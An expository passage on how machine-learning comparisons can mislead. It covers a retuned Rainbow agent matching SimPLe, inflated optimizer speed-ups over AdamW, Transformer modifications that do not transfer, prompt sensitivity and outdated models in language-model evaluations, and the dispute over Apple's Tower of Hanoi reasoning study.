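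### An agent tuned for ten times the data

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by rewarding its actions, for example with points in a video game. A model-free agent learns directly from its own play. A model-based agent also learns to predict how the game responds to each action, and uses those predictions to practise or plan.

In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) introduced SimPLe, a model-based agent. They trained a network to predict the next video frame and reward, then let the agent practise in the game the network simulated. On each of 26 Atari games, SimPLe had about 100,000 interactions with the real game, or two hours of play, and 15 million with the simulated one. The main comparison was with Rainbow, a leading model-free agent that stores its past play and learns from it repeatedly (experience replay).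 SimPLe learned from less data than Rainbow on almost all the games. On more than half of them, Rainbow needed at least twice as many interactions to reach the same score, and on Freeway it needed more than ten times as many. Kaiser and colleagues took this as evidence for model-based reinforcement learning generally.

They described their version of Rainbow as "highly tuned", and they had spent considerable time on it. But they had tuned it to perform well after a million interactions, ten times as many as the test allowed.

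van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, had a theoretical reason to doubt the result. Suppose a learned model is perfect, and the agent uses it only to ask what happened after situations it has already met. The answers will be the same as the stored record of play, so an imperfect model used in this way should not beat replay. The argument does not fully cover SimPLe, which started from real situations but then imagined up to 50 steps ahead. Still, it suggested that Rainbow ought to have been more competitive.

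Van Hasselt and colleagues reran Rainbow with three changes. It learned after every interaction instead of every fourth one, began learning after 1,600 interactions instead of 20,000, and looked 20 steps ahead instead of 3 when crediting an action with later rewards. The first two changes matter a great deal in a test of only 100,000 interactions, because they allowed nearly 100,000 updates, when the original settings would have made about 20,000. The retuned agent matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions and was roughly 25% ahead by 100,000. It replayed only 3.2 million stored steps, compared with the 15.2 million that SimPLe had simulated. The researchers had not tuned it exhaustively and expected further tuning to help.

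Rainbow beat SimPLe on 17 of the 26 games. Two equally good agents would split 26 games at least that unevenly about one time in six, so the count alone is weak evidence that Rainbow was better. The comparison also used SimPLe's first version. Kaiser and colleagues later improved SimPLe, and in the final version of their paper they report that SimPLe and the retuned Rainbow each win 13 games.

Castro (2025) therefore overstates the result in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* when recalling that proper tuning made Rainbow "significantly stronger". The evidence overturned the claim that SimPLe, the model-based agent, was far ahead, but it does not support the opposite claim. SimPLe did show that an agent can learn many Atari games by practising mostly inside a learned simulation.

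Castro's main point is that researchers define an algorithm in mathematics but test a program, which contains many choices the mathematics leaves out. For example, in Atari games that give the player several lives, two popular software libraries end a round by default when the player loses one life, and two others continue until the game is over. In Castro's experiments with DQN, the agent on which Rainbow builds, this choice had a large effect on the score. So did the number of video frames the agent sees at once and the number of frames for which it repeats each action. Whether DQN or Rainbow ranked higher depended on the selection of games.

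A name such as "DQN" therefore covers many configurations even when everyone agrees on the equations. The line between model-free and model-based agents is also blurry. van Hasselt and colleagues point out that a memory of past play can count as a limited kind of model, and that an agent learning from it offline is planning in much the same sense as SimPLe. On that reading, the comparison was between two model-based agents.

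### How much faster than AdamW?

Most developers of language models have trained them with an optimizer called AdamW. At each training step it changes a weight $w$ by the amount

$$\Delta w = -\eta\left(\lambda w + \frac{m}{\epsilon + \sqrt{v}}\right).$$

AdamW computes this step separately for each weight. $m$ is a running average of the gradient, which measures how the error changes with that weight, and $v$ is a running average of the gradient's square. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step, $\lambda$ pulls weights towards zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

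Newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP treat a layer's weights as a matrix. If the averaged gradient matrix factors as $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, Muon replaces it with approximately $UV^\top$. Dropping $\Sigma$ gives the directions about the same strength, so a few of them no longer dominate the update.

Papers introducing new optimizers have typically claimed that these optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) traced much of this advantage to poor settings for AdamW. Several of the papers took their AdamW baseline from GPT-3's 2020 training recipe. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, a gain as large as those claimed for many of the new optimizers.

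They then compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, they varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any value that clearly reduced the error, and repeated the process until nothing helped. To measure a speed-up, they fitted a curve for AdamW at each model size $N$,

$$\hat{L}_N(D) = \alpha_N D^{-B_N} + \beta_N,$$

where $D$ is the amount of training data and $\hat{L}$ the predicted loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. If a rival reached some loss with $D_{\text{rival}}$ words of data, they used the curve to find the amount $D_{\text{AdamW}}$ that AdamW would need to reach the same loss. The speed-up is $D_{\text{AdamW}}/D_{\text{rival}}$.

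No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Muon and SOAP were around 1.3 times as fast on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the small gain in loss did not improve scores on ordinary benchmarks, where the AdamW model averaged 67.15% and the Muon model 66.98%. The paper that introduced SOAP, one of the few earlier ones to tune AdamW separately, had claimed a speed-up of 1.4. Wen and colleagues note that this claim was the closest to what they measured.

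A weaker claim about the class survived the re-test. For models below 520 million parameters, optimizers that work on whole matrices consistently beat those that treat each weight separately. This advantage still depends on the conditions. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), another large comparison from the same month, ranked two optimizers that treat each weight separately above Muon, which works on whole matrices. Wen and colleagues suspect that the reason is batch size, the amount of text processed before each update. The other study did its most careful tuning with batches of at most 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments), while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. The name "Muon" is also slightly misleading in these tests, because AdamW handles some parts of the network, such as the output layer.

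In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) soon challenged the conclusion that Muon's advantage fades in larger models. They argued that the fading comes from poorly chosen settings. A full search for settings on a large model takes too much compute, so researchers tune small models and extrapolate. Qiu and colleagues worked out how the learning rate and weight decay should change as a network grows. With those rules, Muon, SOAP and the related optimizer Shampoo stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly disappeared when the rules were incorrect.

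Speed-ups are very sensitive to such choices because loss falls so slowly as training grows. If loss is proportional to $C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is the amount of computing, then

$$\frac{dC}{C} = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{dL}{L}.$$

Qiu and colleagues cite an estimate of $\alpha$ as low as 0.05. At that value, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in compute, so a slightly wrong learning rate can create or erase an entire speed-up. Wen and colleagues also extrapolated their settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models. A full search for AdamW showed that the extrapolation was accurate, but they don't describe a similar check for Muon. Their study, which was meant to correct unequal tuning, may therefore have slightly undertuned Muon.

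Evidence from larger models favours Muon too. Wen and colleagues had extrapolated that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a model with 7 billion parameters and a modest amount of training data. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW on models trained at Nvidia with up to 72 billion parameters and a trillion tokens or more. This does not directly refute the prediction, because these models were trained on far more data per parameter and in batches of up to 100 million tokens, a size at which AdamW deteriorates. Khona and colleagues also carried learning rates from one optimizer to another using a type of rule that Qiu and colleagues consider incorrect. Still, the results make it hard to maintain that Muon's advantage simply vanishes in large models.

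Whether Muon is faster than AdamW also depends on whether they are compared by data or by training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) tested both on two language models and two image classifiers, starting each pair of runs from the same initial weights. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs. With equal training time, Muon was ahead on images but AdamW was ahead on language, because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of the time in the implementation tested. Wen and colleagues had put this overhead at under 10% with good code, so the training-time result may be due to the implementation. With a single randomly chosen setting for each optimizer, Muon was 13.66% worse than its own best on a measure of performance over the whole of training, compared with 7.52% for AdamW. Someone with no time to tune might therefore reasonably choose AdamW, even if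 Muon performs better when tuned.

### Changes to the Transformer that did not carry over

Researchers have proposed many modifications to the Transformer, usually with experiments in which the new version beats the old one. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues reimplemented more than 40 of them in a single codebase at Google. The baseline had 223 million parameters. They trained every variant on the same text with almost the same settings, then tested it on language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation.

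In the main results, only 15 of 51 variants finished training with a lower loss than the baseline, some only barely. Several of the clearer successes had more parameters or ran more slowly, and others had been developed in the same codebase. The remaining successes were mostly small changes, such as SwiGLU (a different form of the layers between the attention layers) and RMS normalization (a simpler way of keeping the numbers in a network within range). Both have since become standard.

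Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent asked the same question about newer proposals in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). Their baseline had 1.2 billion parameters and already included SwiGLU and RMS normalization. They tested 19 modifications (the paper's count of 20 includes the baseline). They trained each model on about 23 billion tokens with the same settings, and their main score was average accuracy on 12 benchmarks.

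To decide which differences were real, they first measured the noise floor, the spread of scores that appears when only the seed changes. Three baseline runs scored 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, with a standard deviation of 0.208 percentage points. They then expressed every other score $x$ as a distance from the baseline average in those units:

$$z = \frac{x - 48.29}{0.208}.$$

A value above 2 or below −2 would be unusual if a modification had no effect. But with 19 tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 62%. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. After the correction, two of the six modifications that scored above 2 were still significantly better than the baseline, and five of the six that scored below −2 were still significantly worse.

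They also trained 13 configurations, including the baseline, with 3 billion parameters. Some of the results were:

| Modification | Change at 1.2 billion (percentage points) | $z$ at 1.2 billion | Change at 3 billion (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | +0.93 | +4.47 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | +0.67 | +3.19 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm | +0.53 | +2.51 | +1.39 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | +0.34 | +1.60 | +1.69 |
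| HyperConnections | −2.03 | −9.79 | Training failed |
| Sigmoid Attention | −16.12 | −77.68 | −18.03 |

The two that passed were Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, and HybridNorm, which changes where normalization happens. HybridNorm then failed at 3 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues trained it with three seeds, and every run broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000, so the failure is unlikely to be due to chance.

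The evidence for the two successes is weaker than it looks after the correction, because the calculation treats a standard deviation estimated from three runs as exact. A t-test that allows for this uncertainty gives p-values of about 0.06 for Softpick's score and 0.11 for HybridNorm's, even before any correction. Zhao and colleagues also ran Softpick with three seeds. Comparing those runs with the three baseline runs gives a p-value of 0.0053, which would be good evidence if this were the only test, but is above the corrected threshold of 0.0026.

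This does not show that the other modifications are useless. Seven of them scored within the noise, most after a single run, and a real gain of a third of a percentage point would have looked the same. The results at 3 billion parameters are more encouraging than the paper's title. All seven promising candidates that finished training beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, and the smallest gain roughly equalled the largest at 1.2 billion. The baseline was run only once at this size, so an unlucky seed could have made all seven look better. But if the noise was similar at both sizes, bad luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

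### What a shared recipe leaves open

Both studies held the training settings nearly constant, so they support the conclusion that most of these modifications do not help someone who adds them to a standard Transformer and changes nothing else. The modifications might still help after tuning. This possibility is worth taking seriously because, in the optimizer studies, using one learning rate could hide or create a twofold difference.

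Narang and colleagues gave two reasons for not tuning each variant. They argued that a useful improvement should work with a reasonable range of settings, and that if the settings were the problem, a few variants would have done well with the shared ones by chance. The first reason is a sensible standard for engineers, who prefer changes that are easy to adopt, but a modification can fail it and still be better when tuned. The second is weaker than it sounds because researchers have spent years adjusting the usual settings to suit the usual architecture, so any bias would tend to work against all the variants at once.

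Narang and colleagues tested whether tuning would help one modification, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Its loss early in training was 2.40, compared with 2.182 for the baseline. They tried 25 configurations, only two of which improved on the first attempt, and got the loss down to 2.265, closing about 60% of the gap. This is evidence that tuning would not bring every modification up to the baseline, but it comes from only one of dozens. They also made an exception for a few variants that did better with a different optimizer, so the settings clearly mattered for some modifications.

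Zhao and colleagues hold the recipe fixed because tuning each method separately would bring back the unequal effort they wanted to remove. Giving every method, including the baseline, the same number of tuning trials would also avoid this, but it would take much more compute. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the three modifications whose training failed at 3 billion parameters might be stable with other settings.

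The shared recipe may not have suited the baseline either. Its learning rate was 0.0003, while Wen and colleagues generally found that rates between 0.004 and 0.008 worked best for models with 520 million parameters. Larger models usually need lower rates, and the two studies differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that Zhao and colleagues' rate was too low. But if it was, their comparison was unlikely to reveal the benefit of a modification that mainly helps by keeping training stable at high learning rates.

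Some of the methods also differed from the originals. The version of HyperConnections that failed omits part of the published design because the shared code could not accommodate it. The inventors had also reported success with a different type of model. The failure is therefore poor evidence about HyperConnections as published. In the earlier study, Narang and colleagues asked the creators of 12 techniques to check the code. Six confirmed that it was correct, and the other six did not reply.

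The choice of score also mattered. Sigmoid Attention's final loss was 2.4% above the baseline's, but its accuracy was 16 points lower. Zhao and colleagues conclude that loss can badly understate the harm done by changes to attention. They are right that the benchmarks show much more damage, but a 2.4% difference in loss is not small. By the rule Qiu and colleagues use, it is equivalent to almost half of the computing budget.

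### Why some verdicts lasted

These cases are well known partly because someone retested them, so they don't show how often such verdicts fail. Where the verdict was overturned, researchers had set up the losing method for conditions other than those of the test. Rainbow's settings were meant for a million interactions, AdamW's learning rate came from an old recipe, and the neural networks of 2018 learned from one short series at a time. Each did much better once someone changed the set-up, as the linear forecaster did with a longer window.

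Testing more models did not always keep a verdict from being overturned. The 2018 forecasting study covered ten machine learning methods, but all ten shared the most important handicap, which was learning from single series. The two studies of Transformer modifications reached the same conclusion, although separate teams ran them five years apart, tested different sets of modifications on different kinds of Transformer, and used different main scores. Their agreement is good evidence that the conclusion does not depend on any of those details. It does not show whether the conclusion depends on the fixed recipe, because neither team varied the recipe systematically.

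The verdict on modifications was also harder to refute. It covers only a list of modifications, most of which did not help under stated conditions, so no new invention can refute it. By contrast, the claim that no pure neural network could match the statistical methods could be refuted by any new network that did. Overturning the verdict on modifications would require finding errors in the experiments or showing that the results were due to chance. The broader claim that most of these modifications are no improvement at all could be overturned by tuning each of them, and the baseline, with equal care and finding that most of them help.

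## What does one language model's failure show about language models?

A single failure shows that one version of one model, run in one particular way, got a task wrong. It becomes evidence about other models if other versions, or the same version run differently, also fail. But in many published tests, researchers use models that are already out of date, leave out how they ran them, and then draw conclusions about "AI" as a whole.

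### What a test fixes besides the weights

In the disputes over forecasters and optimizers, most of the choices that mattered came before or during training. With a language model, the person running the test makes many such choices after training. For example, in *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave puzzles to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models. They chose the model version, whether to turn on its thinking mode, and the prompt's wording and worked example. They allowed up to 64,000 tokens of output and no tools, and sampled 25 answers for each size of puzzle. They counted an answer as correct only if every move was legal and the last one completed the puzzle.

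The punctuation in a prompt can change a model's score. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between the examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 percentage points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier measurements, in which the largest gap between two formats with the same meaning was 76 points. In one of these measurements, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9% with its worst prompt and about 55% with its best. Another study, covering 20 models and 39 tasks, found that rewording the instructions also changed which models scored higher than others.

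These are mostly the largest effects researchers found, and typical ones may be much smaller. *dQwen3.5* (2026) tests several small models on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, with two ways of marking where the code begins and ends. In the seven comparisons for models with up to about 1.4 billion parameters in their main part, switching from the benchmark's own markers to ordinary code formatting raised the score by 0.2 to 6.2 points. The overall results barely changed, but the order of two closely matched models could still reverse. With the benchmark's markers, one version of dQwen3.5-2B scored 34.2% and a rival called CoDA scored 33.8%. With ordinary formatting, CoDA was ahead by 37.0% to 34.4%.

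Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four models on seven tasks, using five different formatting instructions. Sensitivity differed sharply between the models, and much of the change in accuracy depended on whether the scoring program could find an answer in the output. A model that does the arithmetic correctly but ignores the requested layout may get no credit. Ignoring the layout is a problem for anyone who wants to feed the answer into other software, but it isn't evidence that the model can't do arithmetic.

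*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which format affected the more capable model less, but still affected it. The 76-point gap comes from a study published in 2024, so quoting it as a fact about current models would be a mistake.

### Old failures cited as current limits

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, uses "underclaiming" for statements that make the best current systems sound much less capable than they are. A common form is citing a valid negative result about an old or weak model as evidence of a limit of the whole technology.

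Bowman's main example is an attack on reading-comprehension systems that Robin Jia and Percy Liang published in 2017. They used a simple algorithm to add text to the passages in SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark, in a way that misled the systems but not people. The best system they tested scored 81 on the original passages and 39 on the altered ones. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 89 and 69. The attack still lowered its score by 20 points, compared with 42 for the earlier system. Yet in 2020 researchers were citing the 2017 result to support statements about "current deep learning systems".

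One reason is that studies of a model's weaknesses appear later than announcements of its successes. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers that analysed pretrained language models at a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT. The median lag between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. The sample was very small, and a similar check of another conference later that year gave a median of two years. Even a two-year lag was long enough to matter, because on a test of commonsense reasoning BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have analysed with almost the same code, got 96% right.

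Bowman accepts that there are good reasons to study an older model. Careful analysis takes time, and researchers often want to check that they can reproduce an effect someone else has found. It is a mistake, though, for them or the people who cite them to leave out which model they studied.

Sometimes the failure is built into the test. In adversarial data collection, people write questions while interacting with a model and keep only the ones it gets wrong. That model scores zero on the test, however good it is, and similar models will probably do badly too. Bowman points out that even a careful human could score zero on a test made this way, because people disagree about the right answer to some questions. Such tests can still be useful for finding weaknesses, but a low score on one is almost no evidence of how often a model fails on ordinary questions.

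Researchers may also cite a theoretical argument as if it were a test result. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Bowman finds this convincing if "meaning" is the relation between language and the world outside it. But on that definition a program could translate perfectly without access to meaning, so the argument doesn't predict how well a model will do on text-only tasks, although several later papers cited it as if it did.

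Bowman thinks that stressing the limits of language models is likely to backfire, even if researchers do it in the hope of discouraging harmful uses. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who say it can't work, and may then ignore their warnings about bias as well.

### An audit of 18,574 papers

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how far published tests fall behind on a much larger scale. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic papers, and found 112,303 published between January 2022 and April 2026 that mentioned language models. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 18,574 papers that tested a named language model on an applied task and gave a numerical result. Most of these were about medicine or fell outside the five chosen fields, which were medicine, law,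 coding, education and scientific reasoning.

To compare models, they used an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The gap for each paper is

$$g = \text{index of the best model available} - \text{index of the best model tested},$$

with both measured at the time of the test. A paper that tested several models therefore gets credit for the strongest. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap also grew by about 4 points a year.

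The main difficulty is that only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could examine gave the date of the test. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that it took place 180 days before publication. The median depends heavily on that assumption:

| Date used for the test | Median gap |
|---|---|
| Publication date, if the paper gives no test date | 14.84 |
| 180 days before publication, if the paper gives no test date | 10.45 |
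| 365 days before publication, if the paper gives no test date | 3.83 |
| Only papers that state the test date (746) | 3.52 |

The best available model improved by about 12.5 points a year over this period, so a gap of 10.45 points is roughly ten months of progress and a gap of 3.52 is three to four months. The 3.52 figure uses real dates, but from a small and unrepresentative group of papers, since medical papers gave a date far more often than coding papers did. We can safely conclude that the typical paper tested a weaker model than the best one of the time, but it is much less certain that the model was far behind.

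Some of the smaller results are also fragile. When a stronger model from the same family was available and had come out within 90 days of the one tested, the median gap between the two was 12.63 points. Most of these cases compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, using release dates exactly 90 days apart. Using OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4, which differs by one day, reduces the median to 8.54 points.

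The evidence on missing settings is stronger because it doesn't depend on guessing dates. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts disclosed whether it was on. Where the model could use tools, 5.6% of full texts disclosed whether it had access to any. Many more papers, 71.9%, described the prompting, but only 1.2% disclosed every setting that applied. Readers of the other papers can't fully reconstruct the configuration that was tested.

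Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI or language models as a class. They adjusted this figure up from the roughly 42% that DeepSeek V4 Flash identified, because the model missed around a quarter of the class claims that human coders found in a sample of 231 papers. The two coders sometimes disagreed, and using only one coder's judgments would give 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the coder. The odds that an abstract makes a class claim rose by about 23% with each year of publication.

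The audit treats "language models struggle with legal reasoning" the same way whether the researchers tested one weak model or a wide range of leading ones, so it doesn't show that half of the abstracts overclaim. A stricter measure counts papers that were at least 12 points behind, either used minimal prompting or left out key settings, and made a class claim without comparing the model with people. In fields where a human comparison would be expected, 8.9% of papers met all of these conditions.

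Gringras and Salahshoor found no evidence that papers with negative conclusions tested models further behind the best one than papers with positive conclusions did. One might expect such a gap if underclaiming were the main consequence of testing old models. After allowing for field and year, the models in negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the best model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Papers with positive conclusions therefore test old models too, and their conclusions may understate what newer models can do.

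The search also missed about 40% of the relevant papers, judging by a check of two broad topics. More importantly, the audit measures how old and how well described the tests are, not whether they are wrong. Nobody reran them with better models, so the audit can't show how many of the conclusions would change.

Forecasting real events is one task where a better set-up did improve language models' results. In a 2023 tournament, GPT-4 was less accurate than the human crowd. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues built a system in which language models searched for relevant news and pooled several forecasts, and it came close to the crowd's accuracy. The tournament result still held for GPT-4 as it was run there, but it was poor evidence about what a system built on language models could do.

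### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known dispute of this kind is about Apple's puzzle study. Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, on puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could control. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

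Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned on, solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time but nearly always failed with eight or more disks. The accuracy of the other reasoning models, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller version of R1, also collapsed beyond some size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, even though they had room for more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

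Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities and may face fundamental barriers. Some readers went much further, including one quoted in VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* who said Apple had proved that these models "don't actually reason at all".

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), much of which was written by the language model Claude Opus. It objected that the models reached their output limits, that some of the puzzles were impossible, and that the models could solve the Tower of Hanoi if they were allowed to write a program. The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant the reply as a joke and that it was full of errors. The objections still deserve an answer because they could be correct even if the reply was a joke.

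The output limit explains very little of the models' failure. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the eight-disk solution needs about 2,600 tokens and the twelve-disk solution about 41,000, both well under the 64,000 limit. Lawsen acknowledges that the models collapsed long before the limit, and suggests that they cut their answers short. But an answer that only stops early would contain no wrong moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move on the eight-disk puzzle typically came at around move 40 of 255. Shojaee and colleagues did remove the puzzles with more than twelve disks from a revised version of their paper. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), a separate test of the Tower of Hanoi, no answer hit the limit, which also suggests that the limit was not the main problem.

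The objection about impossible puzzles was correct. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and the original study had counted every such case as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases, but replied that the models mostly failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve.

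*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Apple had not tested. Gemini had little trouble with River Crossing when the boat held two, the size Apple had used for three pairs. It also solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, though it struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The failures Apple found on small puzzles therefore do not reflect a limit shared by all reasoning models.

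On the Tower of Hanoi, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro also began to fail at around eight disks, even when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time. A more elaborate set-up, in which two copies of the model took turns, did worse, so extra elicitation doesn't always help. The two copies had trouble with as few as four disks, often moving the same disks back and forth.

Lawsen asked four models for a program to print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen concedes that there were too few trials for firm conclusions. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs probably appear in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning. The researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge a model without the tools that products such as ChatGPT give it. Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different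 configurations, as with the program that GPT-5 can write for the Stroop task.

### Does a sudden collapse show a failure of reasoning?

A collapse in accuracy can look like a sudden loss of ability even when nothing has changed except the number of moves. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, and one mistake spoils the answer, then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^{\,2^n-1}.$$

If the model makes each move correctly with probability $p=0.99$, regardless of the number of disks, it solves the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, the seven-disk puzzle 28% and the eight-disk puzzle 8%. With ten disks, it succeeds about once in 30,000 attempts.

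This is a problem for Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), who proposed in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* that a model that really reasons should get worse gradually, while one that relies on pattern matching should collapse. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet again, along with five newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle and found the same sharp drops. But the formula above, which they also give, predicts a collapse for any model that makes occasional mistakes, so the shape of the curve can't distinguish reasoning from pattern matching.

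*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes the collapse to small random errors that add up, because a mathematical model of such errors fits the results well. The simplest version of that model, with a constant error rate, doesn't fit Apple's results. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle 95% of the time, a constant rate would imply that it solved the eight-disk puzzle about 66% of the time. But it nearly always failed with eight disks, so its accuracy per move must have been lower on the longer puzzles.

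One explanation is that models become less reliable as their own output gets longer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave several models the solution method and the current position of the disks, and asked for one move at a time. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. This suggests that each step was no harder in the larger puzzles, and that much of the difficulty lay in keeping track of everything across one long answer.

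Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random errors by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely next token. It still collapsed, so randomness in choosing tokens was not the cause. But a model can make mistakes without any randomness, and those mistakes would add up in the same way.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the conclusion of Apple's paper or the headlines about it. Several reasoning models of 2025 became very unreliable at writing out Tower of Hanoi solutions of a few hundred moves without tools, and a separate team found much the same with a model from another company. Utsho and colleagues' results suggest that sharp drops persisted in some later models, all of which have since been superseded. The evidence doesn't show that the models were not reasoning, or that the limit applies to every language model.

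### A success that took three million answers

The opposite mistake is to treat a success achieved with a lot of support as something an ordinary user can expect. Meyerson and colleagues later used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and they completed it without error.

They ran it inside a system that asked for each move separately, with the method and the current position in every prompt. The system collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of any other, and threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted. If the correct answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, the chance of getting all $s$ moves right with a lead of $k$ votes is

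$$P = \left[1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right]^{-s}.$$

With $p=0.999$ and no voting, the chance of completing a million moves is practically zero. If a move must lead by three votes to be chosen, the chance is about 99.9%. The formula assumes mistakes are independent, which was not quite true, since one move took 18 rounds of voting.

One success proves that a system built on a small language model can carry out a million steps correctly. It doesn't show that GPT-4.1-mini can do so by itself or work out what the steps should be, because the researchers supplied the method. The system also needed at least three answers for every move, or more than three million in total. Someone who typed the puzzle into a chat window would not get a comparable result.

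Gringras and Salahshoor try to estimate how much a score can depend on such support. They start with a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that solved 80.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. They then multiply together the estimated effects of nine downgrades, such as turning off reasoning and removing tools, and arrive at 9.9%. This figure is an illustration rather than a measurement. Only three of the nine effects come from direct comparisons on the benchmark, and each of those comparisons also involved a switch to an older model. The other six are estimates from the nearest published results. Multiplying the effects also assumes that the downgrades don't affect one another. Still, small differences in set-up are worth recording because they can compound: if each of nine changes preserves 90% of a model's performance, only 39% is left.

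The more useful score depends on the decision. Someone who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack should look at the best result anyone can get from it, because an attacker may work just as hard to get that result. A hospital choosing a chat service should look for tests of that service with the settings its staff will use, even if a research team has got much better results from the same model.

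## How much does one configuration say about the average of its class?

One configuration gives an estimate of its class's average score but doesn't show how far off that estimate is. Testing it on more questions does not help, because that doesn't measure how much the members of the class differ from one another. Measuring those differences takes at least two configurations, and in practice several more.

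### Three sources of error

Suppose researchers draw $n_c$ configurations at random from a class and give them all the same test of $n_x$ items, drawn at random from all the questions the benchmark could have included. The score of configuration $c$ on item $x$ is

$$s_{cx} = \mu + a_c + b_x + e_{cx}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the class mean, $a_c$ is how much better or worse configuration $c$ is than the average member, and $b_x$ is how much easier or harder item $x$ is than the average item. The interaction $e_{cx}$ is whatever remains, for example when a generally weak model happens to know the answer to a hard question. If these effects have standard deviations $\sigma_c$, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_{cx}$, the average of all the scores estimates $\mu$ with a squared standard error of

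$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{n_c} + \frac{\sigma_x^2}{n_x} + \frac{\sigma_{cx}^2}{n_c\,n_x}.$$

More items reduce the last two terms but leave $\sigma_c^2/n_c$ as it was.

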